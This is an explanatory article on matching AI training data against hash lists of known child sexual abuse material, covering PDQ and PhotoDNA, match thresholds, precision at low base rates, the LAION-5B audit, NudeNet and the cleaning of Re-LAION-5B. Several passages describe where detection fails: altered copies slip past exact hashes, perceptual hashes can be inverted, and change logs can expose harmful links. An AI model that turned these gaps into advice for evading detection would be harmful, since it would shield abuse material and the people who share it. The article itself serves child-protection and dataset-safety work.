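# Matching training data against lists of known harmful files, and whether the method extends to other hazards

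## How matching against a list of known files works

Companies and research groups train AI models on text and images that software gathers from the public web, often billions of items at a time. Nobody looks at most of these items before training, and some are illegal or dangerous. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries. Researchers have found it in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of image links that developers have used to train image generators. In 2025 Amazon filed more than 1.1 million reports of suspected CSAM in AI training data, according to the *2025 CyberTipline Report* from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives such reports.

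List matching, the usual way to find CSAM in a large collection, is older than today's AI models. Child-protection organisations maintain a reference list of images that their analysts have examined and judged illegal. A program compares each item in a new collection with the list and flags any that is identical to an entry or closely resembles one. Online platforms have long checked user uploads this way, and dataset builders can run the same check on training data. Developers also want to remove leaked test questions, malicious code, terrorist publications, the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and text about weapons from that data. Whether list matching can help with these depends on what makes it work for abuse images.

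### Cryptographic hashes

The matching program compares hashes, which are short codes that an algorithm computes from files. The same algorithm always gives the same code for the same file, so the program can check files against a list of hashes without needing the listed images. A list of hashes also takes up far less space than the images and is quicker to search.

A cryptographic hash depends on every bit of the file. The MD5 algorithm, for example, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a code that begins 9e107d9d. Adding a full stop at the end produces a code that begins e4d909c2 and bears no resemblance to the first. Engineers design cryptographic hashes to have this property, which they call the avalanche effect. Unless someone has deliberately forged a match, which is possible with MD5, two files with the same cryptographic hash are identical.

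That strictness is also a weakness for images. Changing one pixel changes the data in the file and produces an entirely different hash, though no viewer could tell the two pictures apart. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that keeps one of the main reference lists, has to treat the altered file as a new image with its own hash, as IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains. Pictures change like this all the time as they circulate online, and a list of cryptographic hashes misses every altered copy. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, point out that file-sharing services often convert formats or add marks during transfer, without any intent to hide the image.

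### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is based on how a picture looks. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives a small example. The algorithm converts a photograph to grayscale, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid and averages the brightness within each square. It then gives each square a 0 or a 1, depending on whether the square is lighter or darker than the average of the whole grid. The hash of Ofcom's photograph is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. If a website recompresses the photograph, individual pixels shift a little but the averages barely change. One square close to the overall average might change digit, but the other 24 of the 25 digits would still match.

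PDQ, which Facebook (now Meta) released as open-source software in 2019, is a stronger version of the same idea. The documentation of one implementation, on pkg.go.dev, gives the steps:

1. Shrink the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. Convert it to grayscale.
3. Blur it and reduce it further, to 64 by 64.
4. Apply a discrete cosine transform. This rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine detail, and the algorithm keeps a 16 by 16 block of numbers for the broadest patterns.
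5. Compare each of those 256 numbers with their median, and write 1 if the number is larger and 0 if it is not.

PDQ produces a 256-bit hash for each image. To compare two images, a program computes the Hamming distance between their hashes, which is the number of bits that differ. A distance of 0 means that both images have the same hash. PDQ's designers recommend treating a distance of 31 or less as a match.

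The cut-off of 31 bits makes sense because unrelated pictures usually differ by far more. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, ran PDQ on about a million Flickr photographs and compared some 50 million random pairs. Unrelated photographs differed in 128 of 256 bits on average, as if each bit were a coin toss. The standard deviation was about 8 bits, so the cut-off is almost twelve standard deviations below the average. Altering a photograph changed far fewer bits, on average between two and three for heavy JPEG compression and about 18 for reduction to a 96-pixel thumbnail.

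Tests on police data gave similar results. Dalins and Boudry of the Australian Federal Police and Wilson of Monash University took 225,887 images from ten closed or closing investigations and converted each to a randomly chosen file format. They found that 99.96 percent of the converted copies had hashes within a distance of 30 from the original's, and nearly 95 percent had the same hash as the original. MD5 would have missed practically all the copies whose format had actually changed. Perceptual hashes are much less reliable when someone alters an image on purpose to escape detection, and researchers are still trying to develop more resistant algorithms.

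Most CSAM matching uses a different algorithm, PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009. McKeown and Buchanan call it the de facto standard, but they could not test it because Microsoft controls access. PhotoDNA is free for police and child-protection groups, but they must sign a licence. Microsoft has never published the full method, so *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs it from public information. The algorithm converts the image to grayscale, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping blocks. For each block it records four numbers that measure how sharply the brightness rises and falls horizontally and vertically, which gives 144 numbers between 0 and 255 for the whole image. The comparison usually uses the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two images' sets of numbers, so one large difference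 counts for more than several tiny ones.

Neither algorithm identifies what a picture shows. PhotoDNA does not use facial recognition and cannot identify a person or an object, according to Microsoft's *How PhotoDNA for Video is being used to fight online child exploitation* (2018). In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

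### Where to set the threshold

Two cryptographic hashes either match or don't. Perceptual hashes are compared by distance, so somebody has to decide how small a distance counts as a match. A limit set too low misses some copies, and one set too high flags pictures that merely look alike.

Steinebach measured both errors for PhotoDNA on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, a hard test because many of them look alike. He recompressed each photograph and checked whether its hash still matched the original's, then compared the originals with each other to count false matches.

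| Largest distance that counts as a match | Recompressed copies caught | Originals that falsely matched another |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.35% | 0% |
| 100 | 90.35% | 0% |
| 150 | 98.7% | 0% |
| 225 | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 0.6% |

At a distance of 500, nearly a fifth of the photographs matched some other photograph. The tests leave a comfortable middle range for the threshold, but they used only 2,000 images. Steinebach expects that a system checking billions of images against a much longer list may need a stricter threshold than his tests suggest. He knows of no official threshold from Microsoft, and the organisation that runs the scan chooses its own.

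Some pictures are more likely than others to produce false matches. When Steinebach searched a collection of 160,000 everyday photographs, the closest pair was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same shot. The next closest were photographs from a series taken moments apart. Completely different pictures can also match by chance. Nearly blank images are prone to this, so PDQ computes a quality score that lets users exclude them.

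### Who keeps the lists

A clearinghouse is a body with legal authority to hold, verify and share a reference list. NCMEC fills this role in the United States, the IWF in the United Kingdom and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) in Canada.

NCMEC draws on the files that technology companies report to it. Its analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list for companies. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. The IWF's list had 3,224,085 hashes on the same date, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. A person grades every item. The IWF employs 14 assessors for this work and a five-person quality assurance team, which reports to a different director so that it can check the grading independently. The IWF distributes entries in several formats. IWF's *Hash List "could be game-changer" in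 the global fight* records that it chose PhotoDNA and two cryptographic hashes, MD5 and SHA-1, when it launched the service.

C3P runs Project Arachnid, a system that searches the web for known images and sends removal notices to the companies that host them. It looks for exact matches and uses PhotoDNA to find close ones. By July 2026 it had processed more than 176 billion images and sent more than 126 million suspect items for review by 76 analysts in 17 countries, according to Project Arachnid's *A world leader in reducing the availability of child sexual abuse material*. Apolitical reported that three analysts cross-check each image the system finds. C3P also offers companies a free tool, Shield, that compares their files with its list.

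None of the three shares the images. In the United States, *18 U.S.C. § 2258C* (2021) lets NCMEC give companies hash values but not the images, and only so that the companies can stop the online sexual exploitation of children. Companies don't have to use the hashes. Sharing the images would also do harm, because each viewing harms the person pictured again and takes a toll on whoever has to look.

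Sharing hashes carries some risk, though. Ofcom describes experiments in which researchers used perceptual hashes to reconstruct pictures that resembled the originals, although Microsoft says nobody can recreate an image from its PhotoDNA hash. Steinebach wonders how much of that resemblance comes from the hash and how much from the images the researchers used to train their reconstruction software. Either way, clearinghouses have good reason to restrict who receives a list, and they do so by contract.

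A company that receives only hashes cannot check whether an entry belongs on the list, and neither can an outside auditor who has no right to see the images. Users of the list have to trust the clearinghouse's reviewers. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) describes another safeguard that platforms usually have, in which human moderators look at what the software flags and decide whether to refer it.

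### Precision when harmful items are rare

The workload of those moderators depends on four quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of items in the dataset that are harmful. Recall, r, is the share of harmful items that the method flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it can be calculated from the other three.

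Take a dataset of N items. It contains pN harmful ones, of which the method flags prN. It contains (1 − p)N harmless ones, of which the method flags (1 − p)fN. Divide the correct flags by all the flags and N cancels:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one image in a million is harmful, and the method flags every harmful image but also one in every 100,000 harmless ones. In a dataset of a billion images, it would flag all 1,000 harmful images and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged images that are harmful, would be about 9 percent. Even with perfect recall, precision reaches one half only when the false positive rate falls to about the base rate, which is one in a million here.

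Accuracy, the share of all items that a method labels correctly, hides this. A program that flags nothing would be 99.9999 percent accurate on the same dataset. Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021) make this argument about terrorist propaganda in *Do You See What I See?*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, and recommend precision and recall as better measures.

Steinebach cites a claim from NCMEC that PhotoDNA's false positive rate is less than one in a trillion, with fewer than 2 percent of true copies missed. He is wary of the claim because there is little detail on how the figure was reached and his own results show nothing so extreme. It also matters whether the rate is per comparison or per image, since a scan compares each image with every entry on the list. If one in a trillion is the rate for a single comparison, a list of ten million entries raises the rate per image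 to one in 100,000, the figure in the example above. Scanning against a longer list therefore finds more harmful files but, at the same threshold, also raises more false alarms.

Whether 9 percent precision is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged items. Somebody cleaning a dataset can delete all 11,000 images and lose only one in every 100,000 harmless pictures, which is too few to noticeably affect any model. Sending the same 11,000 to a clearinghouse as suspected crimes would waste a great deal of its analysts' time.

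### Lists and classifiers

The main alternative to matching against a list is a classifier, a model that scores an item by its content and can therefore flag items no one has seen before. Shenkman and colleagues illustrate the difference with photographs of dogs. Someone who has never seen an animal can tell when they are shown the same photograph twice, which is all that matching does. To say whether a new photograph shows a dog, they would need to have learned what dogs look like.

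The share of harmful images that are on the list therefore limits recall, whatever threshold is chosen. If half of the harmful images in a dataset are on the list and the hash catches 99 percent of those, recall is just under 50 percent. Nobody knows what share is listed for a web-scale dataset, because measuring it would require identifying all the harmful images that the list does not contain. Some are certainly missing. The IWF added 317,101 newly identified images and videos in 2025 alone, and a scan against its list could not have found them before they were added.

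A classifier can find harmful images that aren't on the list, but when such images are rare, most of its flags will be wrong. If one image in a million is harmful, a classifier that finds every harmful image and wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand will be right in only about one flag in a thousand. Its flags are also harder to check. A match identifies a listed file that trained people have already examined, whereas a classifier's score is an estimate, so someone still has to review the image. Classifiers also need examples to learn from, and hardly anyone may lawfully hold examples of CSAM.

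### What list matching relies on

A hash function works on any file, not only on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Steinebach notes that PhotoDNA would work on any other kind of image if someone swapped the list. CSAM is a special case because of the material itself and the institutions around it.

Matching requires an item whose form stays stable. A perceptual hash records a photograph's appearance, most of which survives years of copying. Knowledge that anyone can restate in different words has no fixed form to match.

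People also have to agree on what belongs on the list, and for CSAM they largely do. The IWF grades images so that its hashes fit the laws of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and the Interpol Baseline, a standard for material that the IWF describes as illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries. Some cases are still borderline. The IWF assessed more than 600,000 files from a UK police database in 2025, and a significant proportion did not qualify, either because they fell short of the legal test or because assessors could not be sure the picture showed a child. In October it began sorting such images into a separate "exploitative" category, and it placed more than 72,000 there in just over two months.

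Some organisation must be allowed to hold the material. The IWF has no special legal right to view it and works under a memorandum in which British prosecutors agree not to charge it, according to the Open Rights Group. In the US, federal law gives NCMEC limited immunity and requires it to minimise access to the images, according to the provision on GovInfo. This permission still matters after a file is listed, because a hash cannot be converted from one format into another. When Google and Meta needed video hashes in their own formats, NCMEC and the child-safety organisation Thorn had to rehash more than 220,000 known videos, according to Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*, which was possible only because the videos had been kept.

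Matching also requires the same items to keep turning up, because a list can only find items already on it. CSAM meets this condition. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, and by NCMEC's count only 13.9 million of them were unique. Of the videos, 28 percent were unique. Images of one child have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files NCMEC receives.

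## The search for abuse images in LAION-5B and NudeNet

Abuse images that circulate for decades are likely to end up in any large enough copy of the web. In 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied harm on online services, looked for them in LAION-5B. When it was released in 2022, LAION-5B was the largest public collection of captioned images. Thiel relied mainly on reference lists and tried to overcome their limits with similarity search and a classifier. Two years later C3P examined NudeNet, a much smaller dataset that researchers use to build nudity detectors.

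### What LAION-5B contains

LAION, a German non-profit that makes open datasets for machine learning, released LAION-5B in March 2022. According to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), LAION searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt text, the short description that websites attach to a picture for people who cannot see it. It then downloaded the images and used OpenAI's CLIP model to check whether each one matched its description. CLIP turns a picture or a piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and gives items with similar content embeddings that are close together. LAION dropped any pair whose embeddings were too far apart.

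This step removed about 90 percent of roughly 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion. Of these, 2.32 billion have English captions and 2.26 billion have captions in other languages. The remaining 1.27 billion have captions, often just product or place names, whose language the software could not identify.

Each entry in LAION-5B contains a picture's web address, caption, dimensions and a few scores, but not the picture itself. One score estimates how likely the picture is to be "unsafe", which mostly means sexually explicit. About 3 percent of entries, or roughly 175 million, count as unsafe by this estimate. Anyone training a model has to download the pictures from the original websites, which ten computers can do in a week, according to the release announcement, Beaumont's *LAION-5B* (2022). LAION also published the pictures' embeddings and an index for searching them by similarity,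 both of which Thiel later found useful.

The best-known model trained on this data is the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose developers used several subsets of LAION-5B. RunwayML released version 1.5, the one that most concerned Thiel. Stability AI, which helped pay for LAION-5B and released other versions of Stable Diffusion, said it had trained its own models on a filtered subset, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Google used LAION-400M, a predecessor with about 400 million pairs, to train its first Imagen model, which it never released. Schuhmann and colleagues had strongly recommended using LAION-5B only for academic research.

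### Why LAION's filters failed

LAION knew that a web crawl could pick up CSAM, and it tried to remove any with a filter rather than a reference list. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes the filter used for LAION-5B's predecessor, and LAION pointed to the same description when it had to defend LAION-5B. The filter compared each picture's embedding with the embeddings of category names to estimate whether the picture was sexual. If the filter classed the picture as sexual or possibly sexual, LAION dropped the entry when the caption or the picture's embedding also suggested a child.

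The search depended on the software's initial estimate of whether a picture was sexual, and that estimate was weak. LAION's team checked 3,456 entries from the finished dataset by hand and found twelve explicit pictures. The software had tagged only four of them, along with 73 pictures that were not explicit. That makes recall 33 percent and precision about 5 percent, though twelve pictures are too few for a reliable figure. Schuhmann considered the errors unimportant because less than 1 percent of the dataset was explicit. This is reasonable for ordinary pornography, but a small share of hundreds of millions of entries could still include many illegal images.

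The team trained a better classifier for LAION-5B, which correctly classified about 96 percent of the pictures in a balanced test set of 3,000. They used it to label entries and let users decide whether to remove them. They again relied on CLIP embeddings to filter out illegal content.

Thiel discussed the filter's faults in an interview with Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). The filter relied on words LAION had chosen to describe unwanted content, and some were poor choices. People who post abuse images rarely describe them in plain terms, and an image model has not learned the concept of a legal minor. Thiel thinks LAION could have removed all known CSAM during the crawl if it had worked with a child-safety organisation.

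Hash matching misses some altered copies, so "all" is too strong. But LAION was already downloading every picture and could have computed a hash for each. Getting a list to compare them with was harder. The user mattmdjaga opened a discussion titled *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?* on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. In it, a LAION member said they did not believe LAION had access to all of NCMEC's hashes.

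### Why outsiders could not check

Schuhmann and colleagues presented the release of LAION-5B as the public's first chance to audit a dataset of this size, but the law severely limited who could check it for CSAM. Searching for or viewing such images is a federal crime in the United States, even for research, as 404 Media reported. Two researchers at Purdue University can do so only because local police have deputised them, and they work in a secure law enforcement facility. Canadian law makes exceptions for research, so some American academics send this part of their work to colleagues in Canada.

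Suspicions about LAION-5B therefore stayed anecdotal. In August 2022 someone reported a worrying caption to Hugging Face, which hosted a copy of the dataset. Seven months later a LAION engineer replied that the link was dead and that LAION had removed the entry anyway. Before the audit came out, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none. Hardly any of those people could have lawfully confirmed that an image was CSAM.

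### How Thiel's audit worked

Thiel began in September 2023 after a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found a caption that seemed to describe abuse. PhotoDNA matched nothing in the sample that came with the tip, but by then Thiel had started to work out how to search the whole dataset without anyone at Stanford seeing an illegal picture.

Thiel could not check every link, because Microsoft's PhotoDNA service accepts only a few queries a second by default. He began with the entries most likely to be illegal, judging by their captions and by the "unsafe" score that LAION had published so that users could avoid explicit pictures.

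Thiel sent the web addresses of these entries to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched each picture and checked it against known CSAM, so Stanford's computers never downloaded the pictures. When PhotoDNA reported a match, he passed the address to C3P, whose analysts are allowed to view the pictures. They separated real CSAM from false matches and from pictures in which they could not judge a person's age.

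MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that PhotoDNA matched 27 entries in the first segment of the dataset's multilingual subset.

#### Searching outwards from confirmed images

Thiel then took the CLIP embedding of each confirmed picture and searched for the entries with the closest embeddings, a method known as nearest-neighbour search. PhotoDNA recognises copies of a single picture, whereas CLIP embeddings also group different pictures with similar subjects. C3P had to check the matches first because searching from a false match would have returned more pictures of the same harmless subject.

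The 27 starting points produced 2,773 new candidates, about 100 each. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of them. The 88 matches were copies of 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times.

Similarity search raised the number of matches in this segment from 27 to 115. About one in 22 of the live candidates was known CSAM, compared with one in 1.8 million across all of LAION-5B, even counting everything Thiel suspected.

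All 88 images, however, were PhotoDNA matches, so they were already on the list and known to some child-protection body. Thiel's initial selection had missed them, probably because LAION's classifier had given them lower scores. He used the embeddings to choose which other images to check against the list, which matters a great deal when checking every image is impractical.

#### Matching exact hashes

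NCMEC also gave Thiel access to a list of cryptographic hashes. LAION had computed exact hashes of its images in early 2023 to guard against anyone replacing the picture behind a link (LAION, 2024). Thiel could compare these hashes with NCMEC's without fetching any pictures.

This kind of comparison can check entries whose images are no longer online, which PhotoDNA cannot do, but it misses altered copies. Thiel told Hendrix that the method was not the most desirable, but with so many entries it still found a number of known images.

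#### Looking for images on no list

Only one part of the audit could identify CSAM that no clearinghouse had listed. It used a classifier built by Thorn and meant to recognise new material as well as old. Thiel set up a temporary cloud system to run the classifier on pictures PhotoDNA had not matched, and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P for a decision.

In the abstract of *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reports that the search found "many hundreds" of instances of known CSAM and "many new candidates" that outside parties then verified. These phrases are too vague to give the classifier's precision or recall. But the findings show that a search that starts from a list can lead to images not on it, provided that someone with legal authority examines the results.

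The order of the steps probably helped, because most of a classifier's flags are wrong when illegal pictures are very rare. Thiel ran his classifier on pictures that he had already selected for high scores or for their closeness to confirmed CSAM. If one in a hundred of those was unlisted CSAM, a classifier that caught them all and wrongly flagged one harmless picture in a thousand would be right in about ten flags out of eleven. Nobody knows the real proportion, but even a modest increase in the base rate greatly reduces how many pictures analysts must check for each one they confirm.

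### How many images he found

Press reports gave several different totals. Most of them fit together once it is clear what each one counts.

The largest count, 3,226, is the number of entries that Thiel suspected by any method. Outside reviewers validated 1,008 of them. LAION describes the 1,008 as links that were live at the time and led to CSAM or likely CSAM. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that some images appear among them more than once. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* gives the total as "hundreds of known images", which excludes images that were not on any list.

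The origin of two other figures is unclear. *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (David, 2023) reported at least 1,679 illegal images, and 404 Media mentioned "at least 2,000" suspected entries in the same article that gave the total of 3,226. Both figures probably come from earlier drafts of the report, since 404 Media saw it before publication and Stanford's catalogue lists seven modifications between December 21, 2023 and April 23, 2024. The best figures to use are 3,226 suspected and 1,008 validated.

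C3P did not necessarily reject the other 2,218. Its analysts could confirm a picture only if it was still online, and some pictures were too ambiguous to classify. An exact match with NCMEC's list is strong evidence of what a link once led to, even if the link is now dead.

#### What the audit missed

About 30 percent of the links Thiel checked no longer worked. If dead links had led to CSAM as often as live ones, the true number would be about 43 percent higher than the number found through live links. Thiel expects CSAM to disappear from the web faster than other pictures because people try to remove it. He told Hendrix that the problem might be 30 to 50 percent bigger than what he could analyse, and that his gut feeling was that it was two to five times what he had found.

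Dead links, incomplete reference lists and a lack of access to the pictures as LAION had originally downloaded them all limited Thiel's search. He started from LAION's "unsafe" score, which was unreliable. According to The Register, he examined more than 32 million data points, about half a percent of the dataset. Most of the CSAM he found had high scores, but he had looked at high-scoring entries first, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the dataset.

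A later check by LAION is some evidence against the higher guesses. LAION compared its hashes for the whole dataset with lists from C3P, the IWF and Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead. LAION treats that number as an upper limit for material its partners knew about. The limit doesn't cover unlisted images, and because LAION used exact hashes, it doesn't cover altered copies of listed images either.

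Many of the pictures were on large social media and blogging platforms, some of which had been matching uploads against lists for years. Thiel attributes this to platforms usually checking a picture only once, when someone uploads it. They never checked pictures uploaded before they adopted the technology, and a picture that passed the check stays up even if a clearinghouse lists it the following month. A web crawl collects both kinds. He suggests that platforms scan their old content. Training datasets also need repeat scans, because a picture may be listed after the first scan.

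#### What it meant for models

Thiel thought that anyone who had downloaded all the pictures in LAION-5B almost certainly possessed CSAM, unless they had taken extraordinary steps to prevent it. The effect on models is less certain. An image generator can combine concepts learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children, so its ability to produce abuse images does not prove that it was trained on any. Thiel thought that real abuse images in the training data probably still had some influence. He was more worried about repeated copies, because a model trained on the same picture several times is more likely to produce something resembling the actual victim.

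LAION withdrew its datasets on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. Thiel had scanned only LAION's data, as Fortune (2023) noted, but he suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. He could audit LAION's data because it was open, and outsiders could not test his suspicion about companies that kept their training data secret.

### NudeNet

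NudeNet was also openly available, and could be downloaded from Academic Torrents from June 2019. It contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography websites. Researchers used it to train software that detects nudity, including classifiers for content moderation. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) announced that it had found nearly 680 images of minors in the dataset that it knew or suspected to be abusive or exploitative. C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that more than 120 of these showed victims whom the authorities had identified or who were already known.

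C3P had a much easier job than Thiel. NudeNet consists of image files, so there were no dead links, and C3P's own analysts could lawfully view the matches. They combined image matching with manual review but did not search for abuse material that was new to C3P, so 680 is a minimum.

The dataset had spread widely in the six years before anyone announced such a check. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. Running the classifier doesn't require a copy of the images, but people who worked with the dataset may have had illegal files on their computers without knowing it. C3P sent Academic Torrents a removal notice, and the images it had identified are no longer available there, though the removal doesn't affect copies people have already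 downloaded.

### Why the rates differ so much

The share of harmful images appears to be thousands of times higher in NudeNet than in LAION-5B.

| | LAION-5B | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5.85 billion links | More than 700,000 images |
| Harmful items found | 1,008 validated, 3,226 suspected | Nearly 680 known or suspected |
| Share of the dataset | One in 5.8 million validated, one in 1.8 million suspected | About one in 1,000 |

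Much of the gap comes from what the datasets contain. NudeNet's makers set out to collect nude pictures, while LAION gathered captioned pictures of all kinds, and only about 3 percent of its entries scored as unsafe. If all 3,226 suspected entries were in that 3 percent, they would be about one in every 54,000 entries there. LAION had also tried, imperfectly, to filter out illegal pictures.

Thiel also examined only a small part of the dataset, so dividing the number of suspected entries he found by 5.85 billion treats every unchecked entry as harmless. If the suspected entries all came from the 32 million data points he examined, they made up about one in 10,000 of those.

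The organisations also counted different things. C3P's 680 includes other harmful material of minors as well as images of abuse and exploitation, and reviewers could include images they only suspected. The 120 or so images of identified or known victims are closer to what a reference list would contain, and they amount to about one in 6,000. That is less than twice the rate in the part of LAION-5B that Thiel examined. The categories do not match exactly, so the similarity in rates may be partly coincidence, but most of the apparent gap comes from the choice of what to count and which total to divide it by.

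## How LAION-5B was cleaned and what the cleaning changed

LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024, eight months after withdrawing the original. LAION (2023) said in its withdrawal notice that it was already working with the IWF to find illegal links, and that European data protection law required it to delete such data immediately. Its staff would not open suspicious links because the pictures might be illegal, so they had to identify the entries without viewing the pictures.

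### Matching hashes without opening links

LAION had already computed hashes of the pictures in early 2023 to guard against swapped pictures. It did so after *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that someone who gains control of an old address can put a different picture there and corrupt models trained on the dataset. LAION could now compare the same hashes with its partners' lists, as Thiel had done with NCMEC's, without downloading any pictures.

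Between February and April 2024, C3P and the IWF sent LAION 16.2 million hashes, mostly MD5 hashes of image files. Thiel sent a much shorter list from Stanford.

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each link once | about 16.2 million | 2,236 |

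C3P's list was about six times as long as the IWF's but matched more than 60 times as many links. LAION does not explain why. One possible reason is that C3P's crawler gathers files from the open web, which is also where LAION's pictures came from.

Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch also reported a list of 399 links to pictures that were legal but might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them, but removed every link that matched the list.

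### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION argues that its upper bound of 2,236 refutes claims of many thousands of links.

Many of the 2,236 links are probably dead. LAION subtracts the 1,008 that outside reviewers validated for Thiel and concludes that the other 1,228 are very likely dead. That assumes Thiel found every live link, but he examined only about half a percent of the dataset. Some of the 2,236 may never have led to CSAM, since Stanford's list must have included entries that no reviewer had confirmed.

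But LAION's figures show how much exact matching can miss. The lists from C3P and IWF, two major clearinghouses, together held 16.2 million hashes but account for at most 1,147 of the removed links. The other 1,089 or more, almost half of what LAION removed, came only from Stanford's list. Thiel had used PhotoDNA, which recognises altered copies, and a list from NCMEC, which was not among LAION's partners.

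Altered copies are common. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million web pictures, with a 2023 download from the same addresses. Of the 2.9 million pictures still online, 1.8 million had a different hash. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. If a listed picture appears in the dataset at several sizes, exact hash matching removes only the listed version.

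The overlap between the lists allows a rough estimate of the true number, by the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. The C3P and IWF lists matched at most 625 of Stanford's 1,714 links, or about 36 percent. If those two lists also caught 36 percent of all such links in the dataset, their 1,147 matches imply a total of about 3,100.

This calculation wrongly assumes that the two searches were independent. C3P had reviewed Thiel's finds months before it sent its list, and both searches were more likely to find widely shared pictures, so the real total could be higher. If Stanford's list included harmless pictures, the total would be lower. The estimate also leaves out images that neither search could have recognised. LAION seems to have the order of magnitude right for known material, but 2,236 counts only exact matches and is not an upper limit.

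### The filter that removed 65 million entries

LAION also used a filter that could remove pictures that weren't on any list. It dropped an entry if the original classifier had given the picture a very high "unsafe" score and the text contained terms that child-protection organisations had recommended looking for. The filter removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1 percent of the dataset, which is about 29,000 for every link that matched a list.

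Nobody has checked how many of the 65 million removed entries were CSAM. Nearly all must have been legal, but a developer loses very little by removing 1 percent of the entries. LAION set the cut-off after finding that the overwhelming majority of matches had very high scores. This finding is better evidence than Thiel had, because LAION compared the lists with the whole dataset. It is still weak evidence about unlisted images, which may score differently.

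LAION released a second version, Re-LAION-5B-research-safe, from which it removed most sexually explicit pictures of any kind, about 176 million entries. LAION gives the total size of Re-LAION-5B as 5,526,641,167 entries, over 300 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion. Neither filter accounts for the whole difference.

### Deleting links without publishing them

Dataset builders usually publish their work in repositories that record every change. If LAION had deleted only the 2,236 links, anyone with the old version could have compared it with the new one to get a list of addresses that experts associated with abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix that he had first hoped just to find the links and remove them from the dataset, then realised that the change log would show people where to find the material. He was also unsure whether publishing such a list was legal. LAION's lead engineer,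 Richard Vencu, had once written on Discord that distributing even one such link might be illegal, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*.

Any reference list precise enough to remove harmful items can also help someone find them. Clearinghouses reduce this risk by sharing only hashes, and only under contract, but a public dataset of web addresses has neither protection.

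To hide which links were harmful, LAION deleted them along with millions of harmless ones. Comparing the two versions now produces tens of millions of entries, nearly all of them legal, and LAION considers the result safe to share. The harmless deletions came from the content filter's poor precision, which is normally a drawback. But the old version still contains the harmful links, so the protection also depends on clearinghouses continuing to get the pictures off the web.

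People who already have LAION-5B can clean their copies by deleting everything that is missing from Re-LAION-5B. *MONET* (2026) describes a training set for image generators whose builders did this with their pictures from LAION's English subset. They removed the 1.29 million that were missing from the stricter version of Re-LAION. They then ran three classifiers for explicit content over their whole collection and dropped any picture that at least one flagged, which removed another 1.19 million and left 118.6 million.

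LAION suggests that clearinghouses could hide their hashes in the same way, by mixing them with many irrelevant ones and publishing the result. Perceptual hashes would need more care. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) showed that they can leak information about the images they were made from.

Old copies of LAION-5B remain a problem if their owners do nothing. The Stanford Internet Observatory had warned that open datasets are hard to clean when no central authority hosts them. Hugging Face has since blocked a leftover copy of the original, and its notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, directs visitors to Re-LAION-5B.

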